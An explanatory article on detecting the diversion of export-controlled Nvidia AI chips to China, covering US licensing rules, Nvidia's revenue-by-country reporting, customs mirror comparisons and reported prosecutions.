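# Detecting AI chip diversion through trade statistics and open-source intelligence

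## AI chip diversion and the records it leaves

AI chip diversion is the movement of export-controlled AI chips to a buyer or country without the required US government licence. The United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China since 2022, citing their military and intelligence uses, but some of those chips have reached China anyway. Outsiders learn about the trade partly from court cases and partly from records kept for other reasons, such as company accounts, customs totals, shipping documents, company registers and Chinese tenders.

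An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. AI chips are usually shipped inside AI servers, computers that often hold eight chips, weigh over 100 kilograms and cost several hundred thousand dollars each. Customs offices generally record servers under a code for computers, which is one reason searching trade data for "chips" misses most of the trade.

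Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this remark with press investigations and criminal charges in Singapore. Huang's denial now looks wrong. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions with 14 defendants, which have produced guilty pleas and judgments, along with one ruling that excluded key evidence. A later section discusses the total amount of diversion, which is harder to determine.

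### Which chips needed a licence, and when

A chip that needs a licence today may have entered China lawfully a few years ago, so any finding of diversion depends on the date of export. Here, a controlled chip is one that needed a US licence for export to China on that date.

| Nvidia chip | Licence needed for China from | Lawful routes into China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | August 2022 (letter to Nvidia), October 2022 (general rule) | Export before August 2022 |
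| H100 | The same dates, about when sales began | Practically none |
| A800, H800 | October 2023 | Export before then |
| H20 | April 2025 | Export before then; licences from August 2025 |
| H200 | Its launch | Licences from February 2026 |
| B200, B300 | Their launch | None known |

Nvidia's sequence of products follows from how the export rules measured chips. The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. A chip fell under the 2022 rule only if it combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but had slower links. On 17 October 2023, the department released new rules to "reinforce" the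 first set. These dropped the link-speed test and set limits based on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits.

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence. In Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts the resulting charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments at $4.5 billion, a rough indication of the lawful sales the company had expected. The government granted some H20 licences in August 2025, but sales under them brought in only about $60 million.

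Sales of the more powerful H200 were less predictable. The US government eased its licensing policy in January 2026, and Nvidia received a licence for small amounts in February. The licence required each H200 to be inspected in the United States, and so incur a 25% import tariff, before going on to the customer. Every lawful chip should therefore have a US customs entry. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first H200s had shipped by late August, though Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. But in the quarter to 25 October, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). An analyst who relied on the August forecast could easily have mistaken a lawful H200 in a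 Chinese data centre that autumn for a smuggled one.

Until 19 November 2026, companies in most of South-East Asia, including Malaysia and Singapore, could import H100s without a licence if they were not headquartered in China or buying for someone who was. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports on the sales. The requirement also applies to re-exports (sending imported goods on to another country) and to transfers inside the five countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some goods already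 in transit have a 30-day grace period, so a server that reached Malaysia without a licence in early December 2026 may have arrived lawfully.

All of these rules depend on what the chip is and where it, or its buyer, is based. The Entity List, by contrast, is the Commerce Department's list of specific organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US technology. A listed organisation may need one even for equipment that other organisations in the same country can buy without one. Kelley Drye's law-firm bulletin *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that the department announced 140 additions in December 2024 alone. The list is public and each entry has a date, which an investigator has to check against the date of the sale.

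### Lawful trade that resembles diversion

Much of what looks suspicious in trade data is ordinary business. A Singapore distributor might import a thousand servers and lawfully re-export nine hundred of them to Japan, and the customs figures alone would look much the same if it were supplying a smuggling route. Servers also go back to Taiwan for repair. Diversion differs from these flows in the final destination or the final owner, and trade totals seldom show either.

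Chips bought before they were controlled can also be mistaken for diverted ones. Chinese companies had nearly a year to buy A800s, about seven months to buy H800s and roughly a year to buy H20s before export controls covered each chip. These chips are still in use, and their owners rent them out and resell them. A Chinese advertisement for an H800 server in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of diversion, while one for a B300 server is strong evidence if the server exists.

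Chinese customers can also use chips by remote access, logging in over the internet to a data centre abroad, so that no chip crosses a border. For years this was generally lawful, subject to checks on military uses and on sanctioned customers. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the bureau concluded that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

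The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large volume of computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving those customers.

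It is disputed whether all the earlier arrangements were lawful. The new rule makes assertions about past data-centre projects with Chinese users that Morrison Foerster considers significant but contestable. For detection, it seems safest to count remote access separately from physical diversion both before and after the November date, because even a forbidden rental does not move the chips.

Whether an arrangement counts as diversion can depend on who owns the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that chips for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent already needed a licence, wherever the company took delivery. In 2025, a Malaysian company that owned a thousand H100s in a Malaysian data centre could generally rent them lawfully to a Chinese technology firm. It would have been diversion if the Chinese firm's own Malaysian subsidiary had bought the same chips for the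 same data centre without a licence. Much of the argument over Megaspeed, a Singapore company discussed in a later section, concerns this distinction.

### One server and its records

In a hypothetical sale, a Malaysian company ordered a server with eight H100s in 2024. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chips to Nvidia's design. A Taiwanese assembler (Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the largest) mounted them in a server. A brand such as Dell or Super Micro sold the server to a distributor in Singapore, which sold it to the Malaysian company.

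A diverted server may well have flown directly from Taiwan to South-East Asia. US licensing rules still applied to it, because they cover certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, but US customs would have no record of it. American export statistics are therefore a poor place to start looking for diversion.

Each hand-over leaves some trace, though seldom one that the public can read.

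| Step | Records | Who holds them | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the chips | Orders and serial numbers; revenue by country | Nvidia | Orders: the company. Revenue: anyone, in the accounts |
| Assembler builds and ships the server | Export declaration; monthly revenue report | Taiwan's customs; the assembler | Declaration: officials. Revenue and customs totals: anyone |
| Server brand sells it | Invoice, serial numbers, warranty file, buyer's statement of use | The brand | The brand, and investigators with legal powers |
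| Distributor imports it and sells it on | Import and re-export declarations; air waybill or bill of lading | Customs offices, carriers, freight agents | Officials; in some countries, also customers of commercial data firms |
| Buyer takes ownership | Contract; company registration; for Chinese public bodies, a published tender or award | Buyer, company registry, tender website | Contract: the parties. Registry: usually anyone, sometimes for a fee. Tender: anyone, while it stays online |
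| Data centre installs it | Building permits, power supply, satellite images, inspection reports, research papers that name the hardware | Operator, local authorities, utility, image companies, researchers | Images and papers: the public or paying customers. Inspection reports: mostly private |

Licence applications also belong in several of these rows. The November 2026 rule will produce many more of them, as well as the exporters' reports on exempt sales. The Commerce Department holds both, and US law keeps licence applications confidential, so the new paperwork will help officials far more than outside analysts.

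In this example, the server reaches Malaysia lawfully. The diversion occurs if the buyer then sends it on to China without a licence, and every earlier document may be genuine. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Grunewald said the quantities range from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000.

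In a US prosecution in Los Angeles, the paperwork for shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid when the goods left the United States, and prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time. So an export declaration can be formally in order and still be of little use to an investigator trying to find out where the goods ended up.

Records from later in the chain can also mislead, because someone with a motive to deceive may have staged the evidence. Prosecutors in a case about Super Micro servers allege that the company's compliance team counted 2,107 machines at a buyer's site in August 2025, but that these were non-working dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that people involved swapped serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection. One defendant, a Taiwanese broker, has pleaded guilty, and a Super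 Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, as EconoTimes notes. If the allegations are true, even a physical count on site is only as reliable as the checks on each machine, and serial numbers are more reliable when someone can compare them with the manufacturer's own list.

Investigators with legal powers can combine such records. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port city, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 out of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China. Nobody could have derived such an exact figure from customs totals, but analysts can use public records to identify a country, company or month that deserves a closer look.

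### Why buyers in China often advertise openly

Intermediaries in the chain are secretive, but buyers and sellers in China often are not, mostly for legal reasons. US export law puts its duties on those who export, re-export or transfer the goods, and Chinese authorities do not enforce it. Buying an H100 in China has generally not been an offence under Chinese law, although an importer who evades customs duty commits one. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen sold H100s openly, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Transformer cites, and a university buying them has had little reason to disguise the model number in its tender. A trader in Singapore, by contrast, risks prosecution. The authorities there charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

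Tenders, online listings and research papers are useful evidence only because of this openness, which may not last. The Chinese government has pressed the country's large technology companies to buy Chinese chips, and in early 2026 Nvidia did not yet know whether China would let in the H200s that the US had licensed. Chinese companies that expect disapproval at home have reason to keep quiet about Nvidia purchases, whether lawful or not, so a fall in open advertisements could reflect Chinese policy as easily as a drop in smuggling.

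## Chipmaker revenue by country: where the bill goes and where the chips go

The first step in the chain, Nvidia's own sale, leaves one free public record. Like other listed American companies, Nvidia reports every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and its reports include a short table of revenue by country. Until late 2025 the table showed a large and growing figure for Singapore, which many readers took as a sign of smuggling to China. Much of the dispute that followed was about what it means for revenue to come "from" a country.

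### Three ways to assign a sale to a country

A seller can assign a sale to the country where it sends the invoice (the billing location), the country where the goods are delivered (the shipping destination), or the country where the customer has its headquarters. For AI chips, these are often different countries, as four hypothetical sales illustrate.

| Sale | Billing location | Shipping destination | Customer headquarters | Diversion? |
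|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company buys H100s through its Singapore office for a data centre in Ohio | Singapore | United States | United States | No |
| A Chinese internet company buys H20s through its Singapore office in 2024 for a data centre in China | Singapore | China | China | No, the H20 needed no licence then |
| A Singapore company with hidden Chinese owners buys H100s for Malaysia and sends them on to China | Singapore | Malaysia | Singapore | Yes |
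| A Taiwanese assembler buys H100s and builds servers, which a distributor later sends to China without a licence | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan | Yes |

The first three rows have the same billing location, although only one of them involves diversion. The shipping destination is more useful to an investigator, but it records only the first delivery and so misses the trip from Malaysia to China. The headquarters location identifies the corporate group that is paying, provided the seller knows who owns its customer, but doesn't show where the chips are.

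None of the three methods would detect the fourth sale, because Nvidia's revenue comes from its own customer, not from whoever ends up with the server. Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, such as assemblers, server brands, distributors and some cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Two direct customers supplied 36% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. The Malaysian company in the previous section's example would be an indirect customer, and its server would probably appear in Nvidia's accounts as a sale to Taiwan or the United States.

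### The Singapore figure

The pseudonymous blogger kakashiii111 writes in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship* that customers began billing through Singapore on a large scale in late 2022, when the first US chip controls took effect. NBC Miami reports that alarm spread in 2024, when Singapore unexpectedly became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024.

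In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, or 18% of its revenue, and $17.1 billion to China including Hong Kong, according to the data-visualisation site Voronoi (2025). Singapore's share rose to 22% in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in July 2025, according to a company filing quoted by the technology site Wccftech. Wccftech adds that the Singapore figure was never purely AI chips, since makers of gaming graphics cards also operate in the region.

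The quarterly reports list figures for the quarter beside figures for the year so far, and the two are easy to mix up. In a parliamentary debate in February 2025, the Singaporean MP Jamus Lim compared about $7 billion of Singapore revenue with $91 billion of total revenue over nine months and put the share at around 20%, when those figures give about 8%. The $7 billion was probably one quarter's billing, which would make a share of about a fifth correct.

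### What Nvidia and Singapore replied

Suspicion peaked in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model and US officials began asking whether it had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws* (2025), said the company's Singapore revenue "does not indicate diversion to China". The spokesperson explained that Nvidia's filings reported "bill to" rather than "ship to" locations, and that many customers used Singapore entities to buy products for the United States and other Western countries.

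Nvidia said in a footnote to its accounts for the quarter to April 2025, quoted by the newsletter waterboystocks, that customers centralised their invoicing in Singapore while the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". For fiscal 2025, Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at under 2% of revenue. It also said in 2025 that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the data-centre compute revenue billed in Singapore, a claim that kakashiii111 reports and disputes.

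On 18 February 2025, the minister Tan See Leng told Singapore's parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia came to less than 1% of the company's overall revenue (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). Most of these went to large enterprises and the government. The ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) shows that the figure referred to the same quarter in which Nvidia had billed 22% of its revenue in Singapore. Tan said it was common for global companies to centralise billing in one hub.

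The two limits, under 1% and under 2%, cover different periods and do not conflict. Together they are good evidence that most of the goods billed in Singapore never entered the country, but much weaker evidence of where they went instead. Tan based the 1% figure on government checks, but qualified his statement about the rest with "we understand". Singapore customs would have no import record for a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia on a Singapore invoice.

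One per cent of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue is $1.3 billion, enough for thousands of AI servers. Two weeks after Tan's reply, Singapore's law minister gave details of the fraud case mentioned in the previous section. The accused allegedly misled suppliers about who would use servers made by Dell and Super Micro, which then went from Singapore to Malaysia. The minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that the government did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). It is unclear whether the government's figure for "products sold by Nvidia" includes servers that other companies build around Nvidia's chips, so the allegations and the 1% figure could both be accurate.

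### Fiscal 2025, counted twice

In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025, Nvidia switched from assigning revenue by billing location to assigning it by customer headquarters, and recalculated earlier years. Fiscal 2025 therefore has two geographic revenue breakdowns, and comparing them gives more information than either does alone.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing location | By customer headquarters | Difference |
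|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Included in "other" | −23.7 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | −3.5 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 0 |

The billing column comes from Voronoi and the headquarters column from Nvidia. The billing figures add up to Nvidia's reported total, apart from rounding. The original annual report, filed on 26 February 2025, is still the better source for them, because newer reports give only the recalculated version.

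The comparison largely supports Nvidia's account of centralised invoicing. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China spent only $4.4 billion in total. Even if Nvidia billed all of that to Singapore, the other $19.3 billion billed there must have come from American, Taiwanese or Chinese groups. Independent Singaporean companies, real or fake, therefore cannot account for most of the Singapore figure.

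Nvidia's figures for the quarter to April 2025 only partly support the claim that nearly all of the customers billed in Singapore were American. Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025) shows $20.7 billion billed to the United States and $9.0 billion to Singapore, out of $44.1 billion. kakashiii111 argued at the time that if the Singapore customers were really American, the US share of revenue should be about 68%, not the 47% that Nvidia reported. When Nvidia recalculated the quarter by customers' headquarters, the US share was 58%, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The recalculation also raised the Chinese figure by about $4 billion.

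So the blogger was right that a good deal of the money billed outside the United States did not come from American customers. But Nvidia's 99% applied only to data-centre compute, while the blogger applied it to all revenue, including networking equipment and gaming chips. H20 sales may also explain some of the gap. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of them in that quarter, and kakashiii111 guessed that Chinese technology companies had paid for at least $1 billion of that through Singapore. If the guess is correct, the 99% figure can be true for that quarter only if it excludes the H20.

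### Why the extra $7.9 billion for China is not diversion

Chinese revenue rose from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion because sales already in the accounts were relabeled, so the $7.9 billion difference does not represent newly discovered smuggled chips. For example, if a Chinese company's Singapore office bought $100 million of chips in 2024, the old method would count the sale as Singapore revenue and the new one would count it as Chinese revenue. The change in method does not affect where the chips are.

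The $7.9 billion is also a net figure, because some sales moved out of the Chinese line, such as those to an American manufacturer invoiced in Shanghai. Nvidia must therefore have billed at least $7.9 billion to Chinese-headquartered customers outside China.

Many of those sales could have been lawful. The table covers everything Nvidia sells, including gaming chips and networking equipment, and the H20 needed no licence during fiscal 2025. Other products can bring in a lot of Chinese revenue. In the three months to April 2026, Nvidia recorded $4.6 billion from customers with headquarters in China, although it shipped no Hopper data-centre products, such as the H20, to the country.

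A stronger reason is that Nvidia could move a sale into the Chinese line only if it knew the customer was Chinese. Someone diverting chips through a front company, which buys on behalf of a hidden customer, would try to keep Nvidia from knowing this. Sales of successfully diverted chips would therefore tend to stay in the American, Taiwanese or "other" lines under both methods. The $7.9 billion could in principle include controlled chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, which needed a licence, but the accounts do not list them separately, and Nvidia would have been recording its own violation.

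### What the headquarters method leaves out

With the new table, people outside Nvidia can no longer track billing through Singapore. The last quarter for which Nvidia originally published a Singapore figure ended in July 2025. A surge in orders from Singapore offices in 2026 would be spread across the table's American, Chinese and other lines.

The more serious loss for detection is that the new table can hide Singapore-registered buyers with Chinese owners. Nvidia can count such a company as Chinese if it knows about the owners. Otherwise, the sale goes into "other", together with sales to every customer from Japan, Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere. That line came to $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026, about 2% of revenue, and a buyer spending several hundred million dollars would hardly stand out in it. Finding the owners requires company registers, because Nvidia's accounts don't identify them.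 The old table didn't either, but it showed how much money was passing through Singapore.

Server makers can obscure the chips' destination even more. Taiwanese-headquartered customers supplied $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and many of them build servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% would be at most about $10 billion, since some of the $42.3 billion did not come from data-centre products. That remainder would include ordinary sales to Taiwan, Japan and South-East Asia, and Nvidia does not break it down by country.

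kakashiii111 regards the change of method as a trick to make "inconvenient export flows disappear". The dispute returned in November 2026 with the US criminal investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), a few months before the Singapore line vanished. An audit expert called the timing "curious" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, but added that people would raise questions even if it were not.

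Nvidia says it made the change because headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from. The fiscal 2025 figures lend this some support, because the change raised reported Chinese revenue by 46%, and a company trying to play down its business with China would be unlikely to want that. Nvidia's motive is hard to establish from its accounts. The SEC has since opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting practices, but *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that it is in its early stages. The inquiry is not a finding that the geographic table was misleading.

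In August 2025, kakashiii111 pointed out that more than $8 billion of GPUs had been shipped to South-East Asia, roughly as much as Nvidia was billing to Singapore in a quarter. These might be largely the same chips, or the similarity might be a coincidence. Nvidia's accounts can't be used to tell which, because they don't give the destination of the goods, as customs statistics do.

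## Comparing customs statistics between countries

Importers and exporters file customs declarations that identify each good by its HS code, an international classification number. Governments add up the declarations and publish monthly totals by code and partner country. A mirror comparison sets one country's recorded exports against its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. Both totals should cover the same shipments, so a mismatch may mean that someone misled one of the customs offices.

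The totals rarely match even when nobody has anything to hide, and most of the work lies in ruling out dull explanations.

### Missing imports in China

The best-known use of the method is in research on tax evasion. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, for 1,663 products. More of the exported goods were missing from China's import records when Chinese taxes on them were higher. Each additional percentage point of tariff and value-added tax was associated with about 3% more evasion.

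Much of the gap seems to have come from importers declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower rate. In 1996, the gap was on average 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed types in the same category. In 1997, China taxed all furniture at the same rate, and this difference fell to about 3%. Clerical errors would be unlikely to produce such a drop.

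Hong Kong was also an entrepôt, a port that imports goods to re-export them. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2008) found that the share of goods reaching China through Hong Kong, instead of directly, rose with the Chinese tariff, even though the detour brought no legal tax advantage. A roundabout route with no commercial purpose can therefore be a warning sign in itself.

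For AI chips, recorded imports should usually exceed recorded exports. Tax evaders produced the opposite gap because they lied to Chinese customs. Chip smugglers have more reason to mislead the authorities in the exporting country, because importing the chips into China is generally legal. An analyst would therefore look for servers that appear in China's import records but not in any other country's records of exports to China.

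Chip analysts also have far fewer products to compare. Fisman and Wei could rank over a thousand by tax rate, whereas the chip controls affect only a handful of HS codes. The nearest equivalent is to compare those codes with similar but unaffected ones, such as the code for laptops, before and after each rule change.

### Why honest records disagree

Exporters generally declare the country where the goods are going, as far as they know, while importers generally declare the country of origin, where the goods were made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia to China can therefore appear in Malaysia's statistics as an export to China and in China's statistics as an import from Taiwan.

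Re-exports can greatly distort these comparisons. In Fisman and Wei's sample, Hong Kong's exports to China of goods from elsewhere were more than five times its exports of its own goods. China's recorded imports from Hong Kong were within 20% of Hong Kong's exports of its own goods, so comparing them with all of Hong Kong's exports to China would have suggested that about 87% of the goods had disappeared.

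Fisman and Wei avoided this by using only Hong Kong's direct exports, but Chinese customs apparently counted some re-exported goods as Hong Kong's own. Some of these goods probably came from Taiwan, which did not then allow its companies to trade directly with China and whose exporters often gave Hong Kong as the destination.

For goods sent from country A to country B, the mirror formula is:

gap = M − (1 + f) × X

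Here X is the value of exports that A records, M is the value of imports that B records, and f is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the price. Import values usually include that cost and export values usually don't. A positive gap means that more goods were recorded arriving than leaving. Fisman and Wei were looking for missing imports, so they subtracted imports from exports. They also used logarithms, log X − log M, to measure the gap as a ratio, which puts large and small products on the same scale.

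In a hypothetical example, Taiwan exports 100 servers to Malaysia at $300,000 each. The Malaysian buyer keeps 60 and re-exports 40 to China at the same price. Freight and insurance add 1% on each leg. The table shows the totals in millions of dollars under the HS code for servers, depending on who declares the 40 servers truthfully.

| | Both sides truthful | Only the Chinese importer truthful | Neither truthful |
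|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Malaysia's imports from Taiwan | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Malaysia's exports to China | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| China's imports from Taiwan, by origin | 12.1 | 12.1 | 0 |
| China's imports from Malaysia, by origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between Malaysia and China | −12.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between all exporters and China | 0 | +12.1 | 0 |

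Comparing only Malaysia's and China's records makes $12.1 million of goods appear to be missing even if everyone reports truthfully. The same comparison shows no discrepancy if the Malaysian exporter lies and the Chinese importer doesn't. To get both cases right, an analyst has to compare the total that all countries recorded sending to China with the total that China recorded receiving.

### Running the comparison for AI servers

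The first step is to choose which HS codes to compare. Countries share the first six digits of a code and may add their own after that, so six digits is the finest level at which their figures can be compared. AI hardware falls mainly under three headings (the first four digits of a code), which are 8471 (computers), 8473 (parts for them) and 8542 (integrated circuits).

| HS code | What it covers | Use in looking for AI chips |
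|---|---|---|
| 8471.30 | Portable computers of up to 10 kg | Mostly laptops, so useful as a comparison |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia's classification for its AI servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | May hold some AI hardware, depending on how exporters classify it |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Nvidia's classification for AI chips on boards and for graphics cards |
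| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips, before anyone mounts them on a board |

None of these codes is specific to AI. Code 8471.50 can cover both an ordinary web server and a machine containing eight H100s, and 8473.30 also covers cheap computer parts. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives the classifications for Nvidia's products, but other exporters may classify similar goods differently. It is safest to download the data for each code in the table separately and also add them together.

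A mirror comparison of Taiwan's exports needs Taiwan's own export records, which its International Trade Administration publishes. The UN's Comtrade database, which holds most countries' trade figures, puts Taiwan's under a code that also covers other Asian territories. GTAIC's *Taiwan Foreign Trade*, a data vendor's guide, uses the figures of Taiwan's trading partners instead, which works for a market overview but not for a mirror comparison. Figures also change after publication, so an analyst needs to keep a dated copy of each download. For example, the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics, April 2025* (2025) marks that month's data as preliminary.

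The adjustment for freight and insurance should be small. Flying a 130-kilogram server at, say, $10 a kilogram costs $1,300, less than 0.5% of a $300,000 price. A 10% allowance might suit cheap, bulky goods, but applying it to $2.7 billion of servers would create a false gap of about $250 million.

The analyst then has to line up the months and currencies. A server that leaves Taiwan on 30 April may enter Malaysia's figures in May. If a country exports $2.7 billion of servers in a month, a three-day delay moves about $270 million into the next month. Quarterly totals reduce this problem. Malaysia publishes in ringgit, and the Taiwan dollar was rising quickly in the spring of 2025, so each month needs its own exchange rate.

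The gap is worth computing only after that, for each code and quarter and, if possible, back to 2021. If the gap was already the same relative size before the first chip controls in October 2022, it probably has a statistical cause.

The last step is to inspect unit values, the recorded value divided by the number of items. An AI server costs several hundred times as much as a laptop, so a code that contains only AI servers should have a very high unit value. The average can mislead when a code covers both. If a country imports 100,000 laptops at $800 each and 500 AI servers at $300,000 each, the servers make up about two-thirds of the value, but the average item costs only about $2,300.

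Some countries record the weight of goods instead of the number of units. Fisman and Wei found that this was the main reason Chinese and Hong Kong quantities were not comparable. Value per kilogram still helps distinguish servers from laptops, since a two-kilogram laptop at $800 is worth $400 a kilogram and the hypothetical server about $2,300.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

The most widely reported trade figures about AI chips come from only one country in each trade. In May 2025, the blogger kakashiii111 added up Taiwan's official records of exports to Malaysia and described the goods as GPUs. Nenni reposted the text in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*. The exports totaled $817 million in 2022, $1.28 billion in 2023, $4.88 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, including $2.74 billion in April.

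The size of the increase is clearer than what the figures measure. Publications gave at least three different figures for March 2025, and the figures for earlier years also differ.

| Source | March 2025 | March 2024 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | $1.874 billion | $402 million | $3.4 million |
| kakashiii111, reposted by Nenni | $1.96 billion | Not given | About $56 million, from the stated growth |
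| TrendForce | $2.401 billion | $161 million | Not given |

Tom's Hardware says its series covers all of heading 8471, including laptops, because Taiwan's website gave data only by heading. That is hard to believe of the 2023 figure, since all computers together can't have been worth $3.4 million if the supposed GPUs alone were worth about $56 million. Adding the $27 million of computer parts that Tom's Hardware reports for that month brings the total to only about $30 million.

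In a post about the same surge, Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips and policy, cited "HS84718", which looks like code 8471.80. The Tom's Hardware series probably uses the same code. If so, it contains no laptops, but it also leaves out any AI servers that exporters declared under 8471.50.

A slightly wider choice of codes could then explain the blogger kakashiii111's higher figure of $1.96 billion. Taiwan exported $61 million of computer parts to Malaysia in March 2025, and adding this to the Tom's Hardware figure gives $1.935 billion, which is close to the blogger's total. This is only an inference, since the blogger's post doesn't name its codes.

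Counting more customs codes would not explain the higher figure in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), because it would raise the figures for both years. TrendForce's figure is higher than the Tom's Hardware figure for March 2025 but lower for March 2024. TrendForce may have labelled April's figure as March's. Its article appeared on 12 May and called the $2.401 billion "the latest data", although April's figures were already out. If TrendForce did mislabel the figure, the real range for March is only $1.87 billion to $1.96 billion.

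Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports increases of both 3,400% and 55,117% over the two years from March 2023. Growth rates from such a small starting point are of little use. The dollar amounts are better evidence if they come from a single series.

### What the surge can and can't establish

Worldwide demand for AI servers was growing fast in 2025, but Malaysia's share seems to have grown too. The blogger's total for 2024 equals about 4% of Nvidia's revenue for nearly the same period. From February to April 2025, the total was $5.33 billion, or 12% of the $44.1 billion that Nvidia later reported. These ratios are crude because a server's price includes memory, other components and the assembler's margin, and some of the goods may not contain Nvidia chips. The same problems affect both periods, though, so the increase is probably real. A better check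 would use a worldwide trade series, such as the Federal Reserve's (2026) monthly figures for AI-related imports from 2022 onwards.

None of this is evidence of diversion by itself, since exporting an H100 server from Taiwan to a Malaysian buyer was generally lawful at the time. Tom's Hardware dates the acceleration to December 2023, shortly after the US tightened its chip controls. That timing is consistent with smuggling, but also with Chinese companies moving their computing to Malaysian data centres and with the general rush to build such centres.

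Heim suggested two other explanations. Buyers may have been hurrying to get goods before a US rule extended licensing to most of the world. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the US government withdrew it days before. Alternatively, companies in Malaysia may have been processing the goods before shipping them elsewhere. A Taiwanese official quoted by the Taipei Times (2025) said Malaysia had become Taiwan's fourth-largest export market in April and attributed this to the realignment of global supply chains.

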